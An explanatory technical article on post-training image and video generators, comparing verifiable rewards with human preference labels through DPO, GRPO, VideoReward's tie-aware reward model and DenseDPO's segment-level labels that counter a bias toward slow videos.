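# Verifiable rewards and human preference labels in the post-training of generative models: cost, bias and scale

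## How a reward trains a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or video, usually in response to a written prompt. In pretraining, the network learns patterns from a very large body of material. In post-training, developers adjust how it uses the abilities it has acquired. Much of post-training relies on a reward, a number that rates an output. The reward can come from people, with an annotator comparing two outputs and recording a human preference label, which states that one is better or that they tie. It can also come from a computation that involves no human judgement of the output, such as a program that runs generated code against test cases. Researchers call this second kind a verifiable reward, though they use the term for some quite different things.

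### From pretraining to post-training

Language models are the simplest case. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in pretraining they learn to predict the next token of documents gathered mostly from the internet. Meta pretrained its open model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers written by experts or a stronger model.

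Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to imitate them, so the examples limit the result. Zeng and colleagues note that examples also tend to cost more than comparisons, since somebody has to write a good answer instead of picking one. Training with a reward doesn't require example answers. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt that is scored is called a rollout.

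Reward training works only if some of the model's rollouts are already good. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent that failed to improve because all its queries were malformed and every rollout earned the same score. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples fixed the problem. Verma also found that reward training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

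Image and video generators go through the same stages. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video Generation Models* that pretraining data rarely captures fine physical constraints or consistent human taste, so a character's face can drift over a long clip or objects can interact in impossible ways.

### From noise to an image or video

Most current image and video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. A diffusion model trains on real images with added noise and learns to remove that noise. Flow matching, now the common form, mixes a clean image x with pure noise n of the same size as (1 − t)·x + t·n, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity n − x, which is the direction from the image to the noise. For a single pixel with brightness 0.8 and noise −0.4, the halfway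 mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting the velocity from the noise gives −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8, the clean pixel.

To generate something new, the sampler draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. It needs multiple steps because many clean images fit the same noisy one and the network predicts their average. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses 40. Video adds a compression stage, in which an encoder network shrinks the clip in height, width and time to a compact array of numbers called the latent, as *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) describes. The model does all its denoising in this compressed form, and a decoder then turns the result back into frames. Compression makes video generation computationally practical, but Li and colleagues point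 out a drawback for post-training, which is that compression in time makes fine details of motion less accessible and so harder to control.

### The objective: reward minus a penalty

Nearly all the methods here pursue, exactly or approximately, one objective. Write c for the prompt, x for the output, r(c, x) for the reward, p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The aim is to find the p that maximises

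average of r(c, x) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The average is over prompts and the outputs that p generates for them. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that p gives to outputs have moved from those of p₀. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty for moving away from the old model holds roughly in place the aspects of an image that the reward doesn't measure. During pretraining, the data constrain every aspect at once. McAllister and colleagues observe that when a model is trained on a reward, whatever the reward doesn't measure is free to drift. A reward for legible lettering, for example, can leave the rest of the picture worse.

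The objective has an exact solution, in which p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce either of two outputs, with rewards 1 and 0. In the solution, the better output has a probability of 73% if β = 1 and over 99% if β = 0.2. A lower β yields more reward but also makes the result depend more on the reward being right.

### Turning comparisons into scores

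People compare outputs more reliably than they grade them, but the objective needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same 69%, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

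A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from preference labels. Training minimises −log P for the choices people made. In the example, a label favouring A gives a loss of 0.37 and a label favouring B gives a loss of 1.17, so a B label moves the two scores together much more than an A label moves them apart. After enough labels, the network can score outputs nobody has compared. VideoReward, for instance, learned from 182,000 comparisons of generated videos.

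The assumption of one hidden score is strong. Zeng and colleagues give a case in which three people rank three answers. One person ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers answer 1 to answer 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will still output scores, but they will misrepresent what the group prefers.

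### DPO: training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The exact solution above ties the reward to the probabilities of the best model, so it can be turned round: the difference in reward between two outputs equals β times the difference in how much the model has raised their log-probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss with no reward in it. For a pair in which A is better than B,

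loss = −log σ( β·log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − β·log[p(B)/p₀(B)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training raises the probability of A relative to the starting model and lowers that of B. It needs no second network for scoring and no fresh rollouts, which makes DPO light on memory and easy to run.

The saving has a drawback, because DPO fits only the pairs in its dataset. In a small example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, the starting model divides its probability between two answers and never gives a third. The data contain one label, which prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability falls to zero, even if some of that probability moves to the third answer, about which the data contain no evidence. Explicitly maximising reward minus the penalty rules this out. Zeng and colleagues also cite a dialogue test in which GPT-4 judged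 DPO against PPO, an older algorithm that generates rollouts. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. One dialogue test with an AI judge hardly settles which method is better for video.

Diffusion and flow models present a further obstacle, since the probability of a whole image is expensive to compute. Diffusion-DPO, an earlier adaptation, uses prediction error in its place. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, carry this over to flow models as Flow-DPO. Training takes a better video A and a worse video B, adds noise to each, and has both the tuned model and the frozen one predict the velocity. Let E be the tuned model's squared error and E₀ the frozen model's. Then

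loss = −log σ( −(β/2) · { [E(A) − E₀(A)] − [E(B) − E₀(B)] } ).

The loss falls as the tuned model, relative to the frozen model, becomes more accurate on the better video and less accurate on the worse one. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can also fall when the model becomes less accurate on both videos, provided accuracy drops more on the worse one.

A strict derivation replaces β with β(1 − t)², which for very noisy inputs is close to zero (a hundredth of β at t = 0.9). Liu and colleagues found that this schedule made the model concentrate on the noisiest steps and produced visual artefacts. They departed from the theory on the basis of their experiments and kept β constant, which improved every dimension they scored.

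### GRPO: comparing an output with its siblings

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does generate rollouts. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs, and a reward scores every one. GRPO then computes each output's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the two failures less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. GRPO uses the group's rewards to estimate how well the model should have done on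 that prompt, whereas PPO needs a second large network to make the estimate.

If all four rewards are 0, their mean is also 0, and so is every advantage. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about the task from that group, and the same is true when all four attempts succeed. Verma saw a run stay at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model. Easier problems help, and so does a reward that grants partial credit, since failed attempts can then receive different rewards.

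GRPO also limits each update. It compares each step's probability under the current model with its probability when the model generated the rollout, and removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set amount, typically about 20%. The full loss usually also includes the KL penalty.

Flow models need one change before any of this applies, because once the sampler has drawn its initial noise, everything that follows is fixed and there are no random choices to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) injects fresh noise at every step, which gives each step a probability. This also makes the KL penalty easy to compute, as a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the tuned and the frozen model. McAllister and colleagues object that such updates are noisy and that close to half of them may work against the reward. Their alternative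 generates two slightly different images from the same initial noise and adjusts the flow towards whichever scores higher.

DPO and GRPO do not use the gradient of the reward. If the reward is a differentiable function of the pixels, training can instead backpropagate its gradient into the generator and adjust the weights in the direction that raises the score. This method cannot be used directly with human annotators or unit tests, which provide no gradient.

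### Where rewards come from

The same training methods can use rewards from very different sources. The table lists six sources and marks where a neural network, which can make errors, is involved in each.

| Source of reward | What decides which output is better | Where a neural network enters |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference label | A person who compares two outputs | Nowhere in the label |
| Reward model | A score learned from preference labels | It produces the score |
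| AI judge | A general model that follows written instructions | It produces the verdict |
| Rule check | A program with fixed rules | Nowhere for a unit test or a matched answer; for images, often in reading the picture |
| Measured proxy | A formula applied to a quantity measured in the output | Usually in taking the measurement |
| Constructed pair | The way developers made the two outputs | Nowhere in the label; a reward model may then learn from the pairs |

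In practice, developers mix different kinds of reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model, trained on about 5 million votes from users of the Arena comparison site, with an AI judge. The judge is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture, and the share of favourable answers becomes part of the reward.

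The term "verifiable" is used inconsistently. Verma reserves it for rewards that a program decides, as opposed to a person or "another neural network that can be fooled". Rewards for text can clearly meet this definition, as with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from checks on mathematical answers and test cases for code. *Flow-GRPO* also applies the term to image rewards that depend on an object detector. The rule that counts the objects is exact, but the detector is a neural network, and if it misses one of four apples, the program will give a correct picture too low a reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends rule checks to video, using tasks whose rules define success.

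*What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiable" in a sense further from Verma's. A frozen network estimates optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, as a proxy for velocity, and a formula then tests whether the motion has constant acceleration. The physics is sound, but the reward can't be more accurate than the flow estimate. It seems clearest to call both kinds of reward verifiable only in the sense that no person judges the output, and to ask each time what supplies the program's input.

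*IsoVRBench* (2026) constructs pairs of videos by altering one property of a generated video, for example by putting its frames in the wrong order. The better version is therefore known without a measurement or a label, but only for the altered property.

Each of these rewards is a proxy for something broader that developers want, and training optimizes the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the true quality of the outputs must fall as the reward rises.

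## VideoReward: 182,000 human comparisons of generated videos

Human labels are most useful where viewers can see that something is wrong but nobody has a formula for it. A runner's coat may hang stiffly, or a smile may not suit the scene. Liu and colleagues, many of them at Kling, the video-generation team of the Chinese company Kuaishou, collected human judgements of such flaws on a large scale. They used them to train VideoReward, the reward model used in their Flow-DPO experiments.

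### Collecting the labels

The team gathered prompts from the internet about people, animals, food, vehicles and other subjects, expanded the set with a language model and filtered it to 16,000. Twelve text-to-video generators used these prompts to produce 108,000 clips, mostly four to six seconds long. Each of the 182,000 comparisons pairs two clips that different generators made from the same prompt. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise the generator instead of the quality, a shortcut that *IsoVRBench* documents. Six of the generators date from before OpenAI previewed its Sora model in February 2024. The other six, released between March and September 2024, supplied about 82% of the clips in the comparisons, counting a clip each time it appears.

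Professional annotators watched each pair and gave a separate verdict on three dimensions. On each, either clip could win or the two could tie.

| Dimension | What annotators considered |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | Whether the picture makes sense, sharpness, detail, beauty, absence of disturbing content |
| Motion quality | Stability from frame to frame, agreement with physical laws, smoothness, clean edges on moving things, enough movement |
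| Text alignment | Whether the subject, actions, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt |

The guidelines told annotators to mark down clips with hardly any movement, but later experiments with the DenseDPO method show that human labels can still favour slow clips.

Annotators first attended training sessions and studied reference examples. Three annotators then judged each pair independently, giving more than 1.6 million verdicts across the three dimensions. They also flagged unsafe clips, which the team removed. When annotators disagreed about a pair, an additional reviewer decided the label. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so it is hard to tell how many of the final labels were close calls.

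### Comparing clips or grading them

The same annotators also graded each clip from 1 to 5, so the two kinds of label could be compared directly. Both reward models started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a VLM with about two billion parameters. One was trained on the grades by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the annotator's grade. The other was trained on the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model.

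Training on comparisons gave higher accuracy than training on grades at every dataset size the team tried. The advantage was largest for motion. On the team's benchmark, excluding ties, the model trained on comparisons picked the clip with better motion 73.5% of the time, against 65.6% for the model trained on grades. For text alignment, the difference was less than a percentage point.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of grades. Two clips may both deserve a 4 even though the annotator can see that one moves more smoothly, a difference that a direct comparison would record but the grades would not.

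### Making room for ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. VideoReward uses an extension that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the idea behind it: a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, so the judge declares a tie unless the difference exceeds a threshold. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. Then

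P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ·exp(−d)),

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ·exp(d)),

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred).

The constant θ is at least 1, and a larger θ makes ties more likely. The threshold is the logarithm of θ. When θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

The Kling team set θ to 5. If two clips have equal scores, d is 0, each clip wins with probability 1/(1 + 5), or one in six, and they tie with probability two thirds. If A scores 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) higher than B, A wins half the time, B wins about 4% of the time, and they tie in the other 46%.

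(The formula for a win by A in the VideoReward paper appears to have θ on the wrong term. As printed, it would limit A's chance to one in five however much better A was.)

The formulas here agree with those in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024), the paper that prompted the Kling team to model ties. That paper also derives the error that results from forcing annotators to choose. If annotators who see no difference pick a side at random, A in the example above receives its 50% plus half of the ties, or 73% in all. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits 73% with a score difference of 1.0, although the true difference is 1.61. Forced choices therefore make clear preferences look weaker than they are. The paper's experiments used language models to label ties, so they don't establish how large the effect is with human annotators.

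In VideoReward's validation data, the ordinary model often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators had called equal. The tie model brought those differences close to zero and kept large gaps for decisive wins. For visual quality, accuracy with ties included rose from 52.3% to 60.5%, while accuracy on pairs with a winner fell from 77.1% to 76.3%. That seems a good trade-off for a training reward, because a false difference between two equally good clips pushes the generator towards one of them for no reason.

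### Keeping the prompt out of the visual score

A VLM of this kind processes its input as a sequence of tokens, and each token can use information only from what comes before it. Reward models commonly take all their scores from the last token, which follows both the clip and the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the same clip can therefore receive different visual-quality scores with different prompts.

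VideoReward takes its visual and motion scores from two special tokens placed between the clip and the prompt, and its text alignment score from a third token after the prompt. Because the first two tokens come before the prompt, rewriting the prompt cannot change the visual or motion score. With this design, accuracy on pairs with a winner rose from 72.4% to 74.7% for motion and fell from 76.3% to 75.7% for visual quality.

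A drawback of this arrangement is that the visual score cannot account for what the user asked for. Strange lighting, for example, might be a fault in one clip but intended in another. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the prompt to the evaluator that produces its quality marks, so that it can distinguish a deliberate style from a rendering error.

### How often the reward model agrees with people

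The team tested VideoReward on a benchmark it built from an outside collection of clips, with 26,500 pairs covering 420 prompts and twelve generators. Annotators judged each pair on the same three dimensions and overall. On pairs with a winner, VideoReward matched the overall verdict 73.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 75.7% for visual quality, 74.7% for motion and 72.2% for text alignment. The best competing model, VisionReward, reached 67.6% overall and about 60% on the separate dimensions.

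Accuracy figures that include ties need more careful reading. A reward model almost never gives two clips exactly the same score, so a cut-off has to define how small a difference counts as a tie. The *VideoGen-RewardBench* leaderboard uses the cut-off that gives each model its highest accuracy. VideoReward gets 66.0% for motion on this measure. Random scores get 59.1%, because annotators called about that share of pairs a tie and a high enough cut-off counts every pair as a tie.

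The team that made VideoReward also labelled the benchmark, which gives the model an advantage, so Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, treat its result as an upper bound rather than a fair comparison. It led by about ten points on both visual quality and text alignment. It did less well on EvalVerse, a separate collection of human ratings, where its scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, against 0.43 for VideoScore2 and 0.55 for the paper's own model.

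### What the reward did for a generator

For the Flow-DPO experiments, the team used VideoReward to relabel pairs of clips by the average of its three scores. The generator, an internal model with one billion parameters, therefore learned from the annotators' choices only indirectly, through the reward model's labels.

On one set of test prompts, VideoReward scored clips from the generator tuned with Flow-DPO above the original's in 91% of cases for visual quality, 81% for motion and 68% for text alignment. With only supervised fine-tuning on the preferred clips, the figures were 61%, 76% and 46%. These results probably overstate Flow-DPO's gains, since VideoReward also supplied the training signal. Human evaluators also favoured the tuned generator, which is better evidence. On VBench, an automated benchmark, the total score barely changed (83.2 to 83.4), with a gain of 1.8 points in matching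 the prompt and a loss of 0.2 in quality.

Separate labels for the three dimensions also let Liu and colleagues measure trade-offs between them. In another experiment, they kept the generator's weights fixed and used a small reward model to steer each denoising step towards a higher score. When they rewarded only visual quality and motion, the steered clips won 86% and 93% of comparisons on those dimensions but only 27% on text alignment. When they rewarded only text alignment, the clips won 70% of comparisons on text alignment and 46% on motion.

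Tang and colleagues saw a similar side effect in Wan 2.2, a newer open generator. When they used VideoReward's visual score as the reward, a measure of image quality rose from 0.640 to 0.648, but a measure of how well clips matched their prompts fell from 0.428 to 0.392.

### Why preference labels age

Liu and colleagues collected new labels because they believed the existing ones no longer suited the generators people used. Early generators made short, low-resolution clips with frequent flicker and distortion, and a reward model trained on such clips learns mainly to penalise those faults. Clips from newer generators are largely free of them and differ instead in fine detail or in how a movement develops over several seconds. The older data has few examples of these differences.

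The team compared reward models on its own benchmark and on GenAI-Bench, whose clips last about two seconds and come mostly from earlier generators. The percentages show how often each model agreed with the overall human verdict, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Older clips (GenAI-Bench) | Newer clips (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
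| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore, which learned mostly from older clips, does about as well as guessing on modern ones. The age of its data is the most likely cause, though the two benchmarks also differ in their annotators and in how close the clips are in quality. The team used only VideoReward's text-alignment score on the older clips, because the footage looked so different from its training clips. Labels of modern videos evidently don't transfer very well to older ones either.

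VideoReward's labels are becoming dated, since the newest generator in the dataset came out in September 2024. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the VideoReward model on clips from later generators, including Veo 3 and Wan 2.2. Its accuracy was 71.6% on deformed subjects and implausible physics, the best result among the earlier reward models, but only 49.1% on text alignment. The *SoliReward* criteria differ from the Kling team's, so the age of the labels may not be the only reason for the model's errors.

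Some labels may go out of date faster than others. Zhang and colleagues collected 29,348 clips from more than 20 generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, and had AI models score them. Scores for perceptual quality clustered near the top of the scale because few clips had obvious defects, while scores for prompt-following and world coherence still varied widely. If human labels follow the same pattern, comparisons of visual quality will increasingly end in ties, but annotators will still find differences in whether events make sense.

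### When annotators disagree

Annotators are also least reliable on pairs of similar quality. Lian and colleagues argue that a tie option only partly helps, because people differ over how small a difference must be to count as a tie. Grades have a similar problem at the border between, say, a 3 and a 4.

Their alternative is to show an annotator one clip and ask whether it passes or fails on a single criterion. Five annotators labelled the same material both ways. They agreed 77.3% of the time on pass or fail and 54.7% of the time on comparisons. Part of this gap is luck, since people agree by accident more often when there are fewer possible answers. Fleiss's kappa corrects for that:

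kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 55% for pass-or-fail labels and 30% for comparisons, which gives kappas of 0.49 and 0.35. Pass-or-fail labels are still more consistent, but the gap is smaller than in the raw percentages, and neither kappa is high.

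Lian and colleagues labelled 250,000 training clips in this way and built pairs from the labels. Any passing clip ranks above any failing clip, even if their prompts differ, so ten passes and ten failures yield 100 ordered pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs were about as accurate as models trained on pairs with a shared prompt (76.7% against 76.8% for deformity and physics). Pairing across prompts makes every label usable, even when a prompt has only one clip.

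A pass-or-fail label doesn't rank two passing clips. *SoliReward* therefore treats them as a tie, with a loss that is lowest when their scores are equal. It does not treat two failing clips as a tie, because one may be far worse. The tie between passing clips is meant to prevent a problem with GRPO. If an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores one good clip much higher than other good clips because of some superficial feature, GRPO converts that score into a large advantage and the generator learns the feature.

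*SoliReward* tested this on HunyuanVideo, an open generator that scored 0.843 for realistic people on VBench-2.0 before training. The score rose to 0.869 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, 0.870 with the Rao–Kupper version and 0.900 with ties among passing clips only. The three reward models differed by less than one point in accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have predicted the result. In VideoReward, a tie means that people watched both clips and saw no difference, whereas *SoliReward*'s Rao–Kupper version also learned from ties between failing clips that nobody had compared. Its result is therefore not evidence against VideoReward's treatment of ties.

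### Recalibrating disputed ratings

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, keep the disputed clips but change their ratings. They used Video-Bench, a dataset in which four people rated each clip independently. They counted a clip as consistent if three people gave the same rating and the fourth was within one grade. By this standard, 28.8% of clips were inconsistent on whether the action matched the prompt, and 42.9% on motion quality.

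Their method first trains a scoring model on the consistent clips. That model then predicts new ratings for the disputed ones, and a reward model learns from the combined set. On pairs with a winner, recalibration raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion. But the test used only 100 pairs, and these gains amount to two more correct answers out of 66 for action and one more for motion. With ties included, the gain for motion was larger, from 65.7% to 71.7%.

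The reward model predicts a distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. Training penalises the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the target, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. The target puts all its probability on one calibrated score, so it discards the spread of the four original ratings, although a predicted distribution could in principle represent disagreement between raters. Discarding the spread is reasonable if it came from carelessness, but if the raters had different tastes, the method replaces a real difference with the scoring model's estimate.

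Zhai and colleagues also found that, as the share of inconsistent ratings grew, training on pairs lost more accuracy than training on individual scores. This seems to contradict the Kling team's result in favour of comparisons, but label quality may explain the difference. The Kling team's annotators compared clips directly, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. Video-Bench's raters scored clips one at a time, so a pair built from two of their ratings can contain the errors in each.

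### What people can judge

Much of this disagreement is over clips that are close in quality. People are very reliable when the difference is plain. The raters in *IsoVRBench*, who compared clips with deliberately altered versions of them, chose the intended clip in 347 of 360 pairs (96%). VideoReward, the most accurate of nine reward models on the full benchmark, scored 73%.

People can also react to faults that nobody thought of in advance. No rule or measurement covers most of what the Kling team asked its annotators to judge, such as whether clothes move naturally with the body, whether an expression changes when it should, or whether the whole clip is pleasing to watch.

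The nearest substitute for human judges is a general AI model, but its accuracy varies by question. Zhang and colleagues compared such models with human experts on 250 clips, using a five-point scale. GPT-5's scores for how well clips followed the prompt differed from the experts' by 0.62 points on average. Its scores for whether objects, movements and interactions were plausible differed by 1.66 points and matched the experts' only 20% of the time. A much smaller model, which the team trained on scores derived from detailed checklists, reduced the average error on plausibility to 0.86 points and matched the experts 40% of the time.

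## DenseDPO: how human labels favour slow videos

A viewer who chooses between two clips judges everything in them at once. Suppose one clip is sharp but nearly still, and the other shows the requested action with a distorted arm. People tend to choose the still clip, and their label then counts in favour of stillness as well as sharpness. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) studied how such labels lead a generator to produce slower videos, and changed how they built comparisons to prevent this.

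### From cleaner clips to slower videos

Video models produce clean slow clips fairly reliably, but their fast clips often have flicker or misshapen limbs. In the usual procedure, the model generates the two clips in each pair from independent random noise, so they can differ widely in how much they move. Annotators tend to pick the clip with fewer faults, which is often the slower one. DPO then makes the model more likely to generate clips like the ones they picked, so its videos contain less motion. Wu and colleagues compare this bias to a known one in labels for language models, where annotators favour longer answers.

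To measure the effect, the DenseDPO team used an in-house model to generate two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts. Two annotators labelled each pair and a reviewer corrected mistakes, which left about 10,000 pairs with a winner. The criteria were text alignment, visual quality and consistency over time. They did not include the amount of motion, whereas the Kling team's guidelines for VideoReward penalised clips with hardly any movement. Part of the bias may therefore come from the instructions, but the experiments don't show how much different instructions would have reduced it.

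The main measure of motion was dynamic degree, from the VBench benchmark. *AnimationBench* (2026) gives the calculation. A network estimates optical flow between frames sampled about eight times a second, and a program averages the largest 5% of the movements. Two neighbouring frames count as moving if this average exceeds

6 × (shorter side of the frame in pixels) / 256.

For the 512 × 288 clips in these experiments, the threshold is 6.75 pixels. A clip counts as dynamic if roughly a quarter of its sampled steps exceed this threshold, and dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that count as dynamic. A fast clip that becomes moderately fast can still count as dynamic, so the score may understate a slowdown.

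Ordinary DPO lowered dynamic degree from 84.2 to 80.3 on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts that call for difficult motion. On MotionBench, which has 419 prompts about dynamic human actions, it fell from 83.7 to 72.6. The VisionReward model's measure of the amount of motion also fell on both benchmarks. Scores for all other qualities, including visual quality, text alignment and smoothness of motion, rose, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen a clear improvement.

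Labels from another team weakly show the same tendency. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) broke judgements of video into 64 yes-or-no questions and compared the answers with people's overall preferences. Preference had a correlation of −0.08 with highly dynamic object motion, 0.26 with very smooth movement and 0.34 with completely realistic movement. The first correlation is so small that the amount of motion barely helps predict which clip will win a given comparison, but a small bias in the same direction can accumulate over the thousands of comparisons used in training.

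### Giving both clips the same motion

The first remedy, StructuralDPO, changes only how the generator makes the pairs. It starts from a real video x that matches the prompt and mixes it with noise n, as in flow-matching training:

(1 − η)·x + η·n.

Here η is the share of noise, which Wu and colleagues drew at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. They made two mixtures with the same η but different noise, and the generator denoised each into a clip. The earliest denoising steps mostly settle layout and movement, while later steps fill in detail. Because the mixture already contains a rough version of the real video, both clips follow its motion and differ in details such as the shape of a hand. The generator also skips the earliest steps, running only the last 30 of 40 when η = 0.75, so the pairs take less compute to produce.

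Using the same η for both clips mattered. When the team used different values, people usually preferred the clip that kept more of the real video. DPO's loss then fell quickly, but the generated videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the two noise levels instead of learning what people preferred.

StructuralDPO kept dynamic degree at 84.7 on VideoJAM-bench and 80.0 on MotionBench, but it improved visual quality and text alignment less than ordinary DPO did. One reason is that similar pairs offer less variety to learn from. Another is that the loss trains the model to be less accurate on the losing clip, including the parts where nothing is wrong. In these pairs, the faultless parts look almost the same in both clips and closely match the real video, so the push towards the winner and the push away from the loser should roughly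 cancel there unless one is stronger.

The researchers took 5,195 real images, blurred a central patch covering about 6% of each, and measured the prediction errors of FLUX, an open image generator, outside the patch. Blurring the centre increased these errors, and stronger blur increased them further. Wu and colleagues infer that the losing clip has the stronger effect in training, which damages the model's predictions for good regions. The test makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it, because it measured errors in an existing model and did not follow a training run.

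### Labelling one second at a time

Matched motion also lets annotators compare two clips second by second, because the same second of each clip shows the same moment. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single label for such a pair has to be either a tie, which DPO discards, or a win for a clip that is worse in some segments. In the second case, training also pushes the generator towards the segments where the winner was worse.

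DenseDPO gives each segment its own label. As in Flow-DPO, let E be the tuned model's squared error and E₀ the frozen model's, now computed separately for each frame f. The label s is +1 where clip A is better, −1 where clip B is better and 0 for a tie. The loss for one frame is

−log σ( −(β/2) · s · { [E(A, f) − E₀(A, f)] − [E(B, f) − E₀(B, f)] } ),

and training averages it over all frames without a tie. Suppose A is better for the first two seconds, the next two are ties and B is better in the last. Training then favours A's first two seconds and B's last one, and ignores the rest.

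Wu and colleagues labelled segments for 10,000 of the 30,000 StructuralDPO pairs. The table compares the resulting models. The last two columns show scores from the VisionReward model on VideoJAM-bench.

| Training | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Visual quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
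| StructuralDPO | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

DenseDPO kept the original amount of motion and matched ordinary DPO on nearly everything else. In a human evaluation on the VideoJAM-bench prompts, participants also judged its videos much more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about equal in other respects.

DenseDPO needs a third as many labelled pairs, but it doesn't save annotators any time, since labelling segments in 10,000 pairs took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each. It does yield more information per hour, because each pair could supply up to five labels and more than 80% of the pairs had at least one segment with a winner. Only about a third of the pairs given a single label had a winner.

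Segment labels might help only because annotators judge short segments more carefully than long clips. To test this, DenseDPO combined each pair's segment labels into one label by majority vote and trained StructuralDPO on the result. The scores were almost identical to those from ordinary whole-clip labels (0.342 against 0.341 for visual quality), so the gain came from training the model on which segments were better.

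One second also seems a reasonable segment length. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, two-second segments gave worse results. Half-second segments did about as well as one-second segments but cost twice as much to label.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Wu and colleagues also tested how much DenseDPO depends on the accuracy and number of its labels. They reversed a random 20% or 40% of the winning and losing labels, and in separate runs halved or doubled the number of labels. All results are for VideoJAM-bench.

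| Segment labels | Visual quality | Text alignment | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 0.376 | 0.863 | 85.4 |
| 20% reversed | 0.368 | 0.846 | 84.9 |
| 40% reversed | 0.250 | 0.782 | 84.3 |
| Half as many | 0.305 | 0.806 | 84.3 |
| Twice as many | 0.395 | 0.882 | 85.6 |

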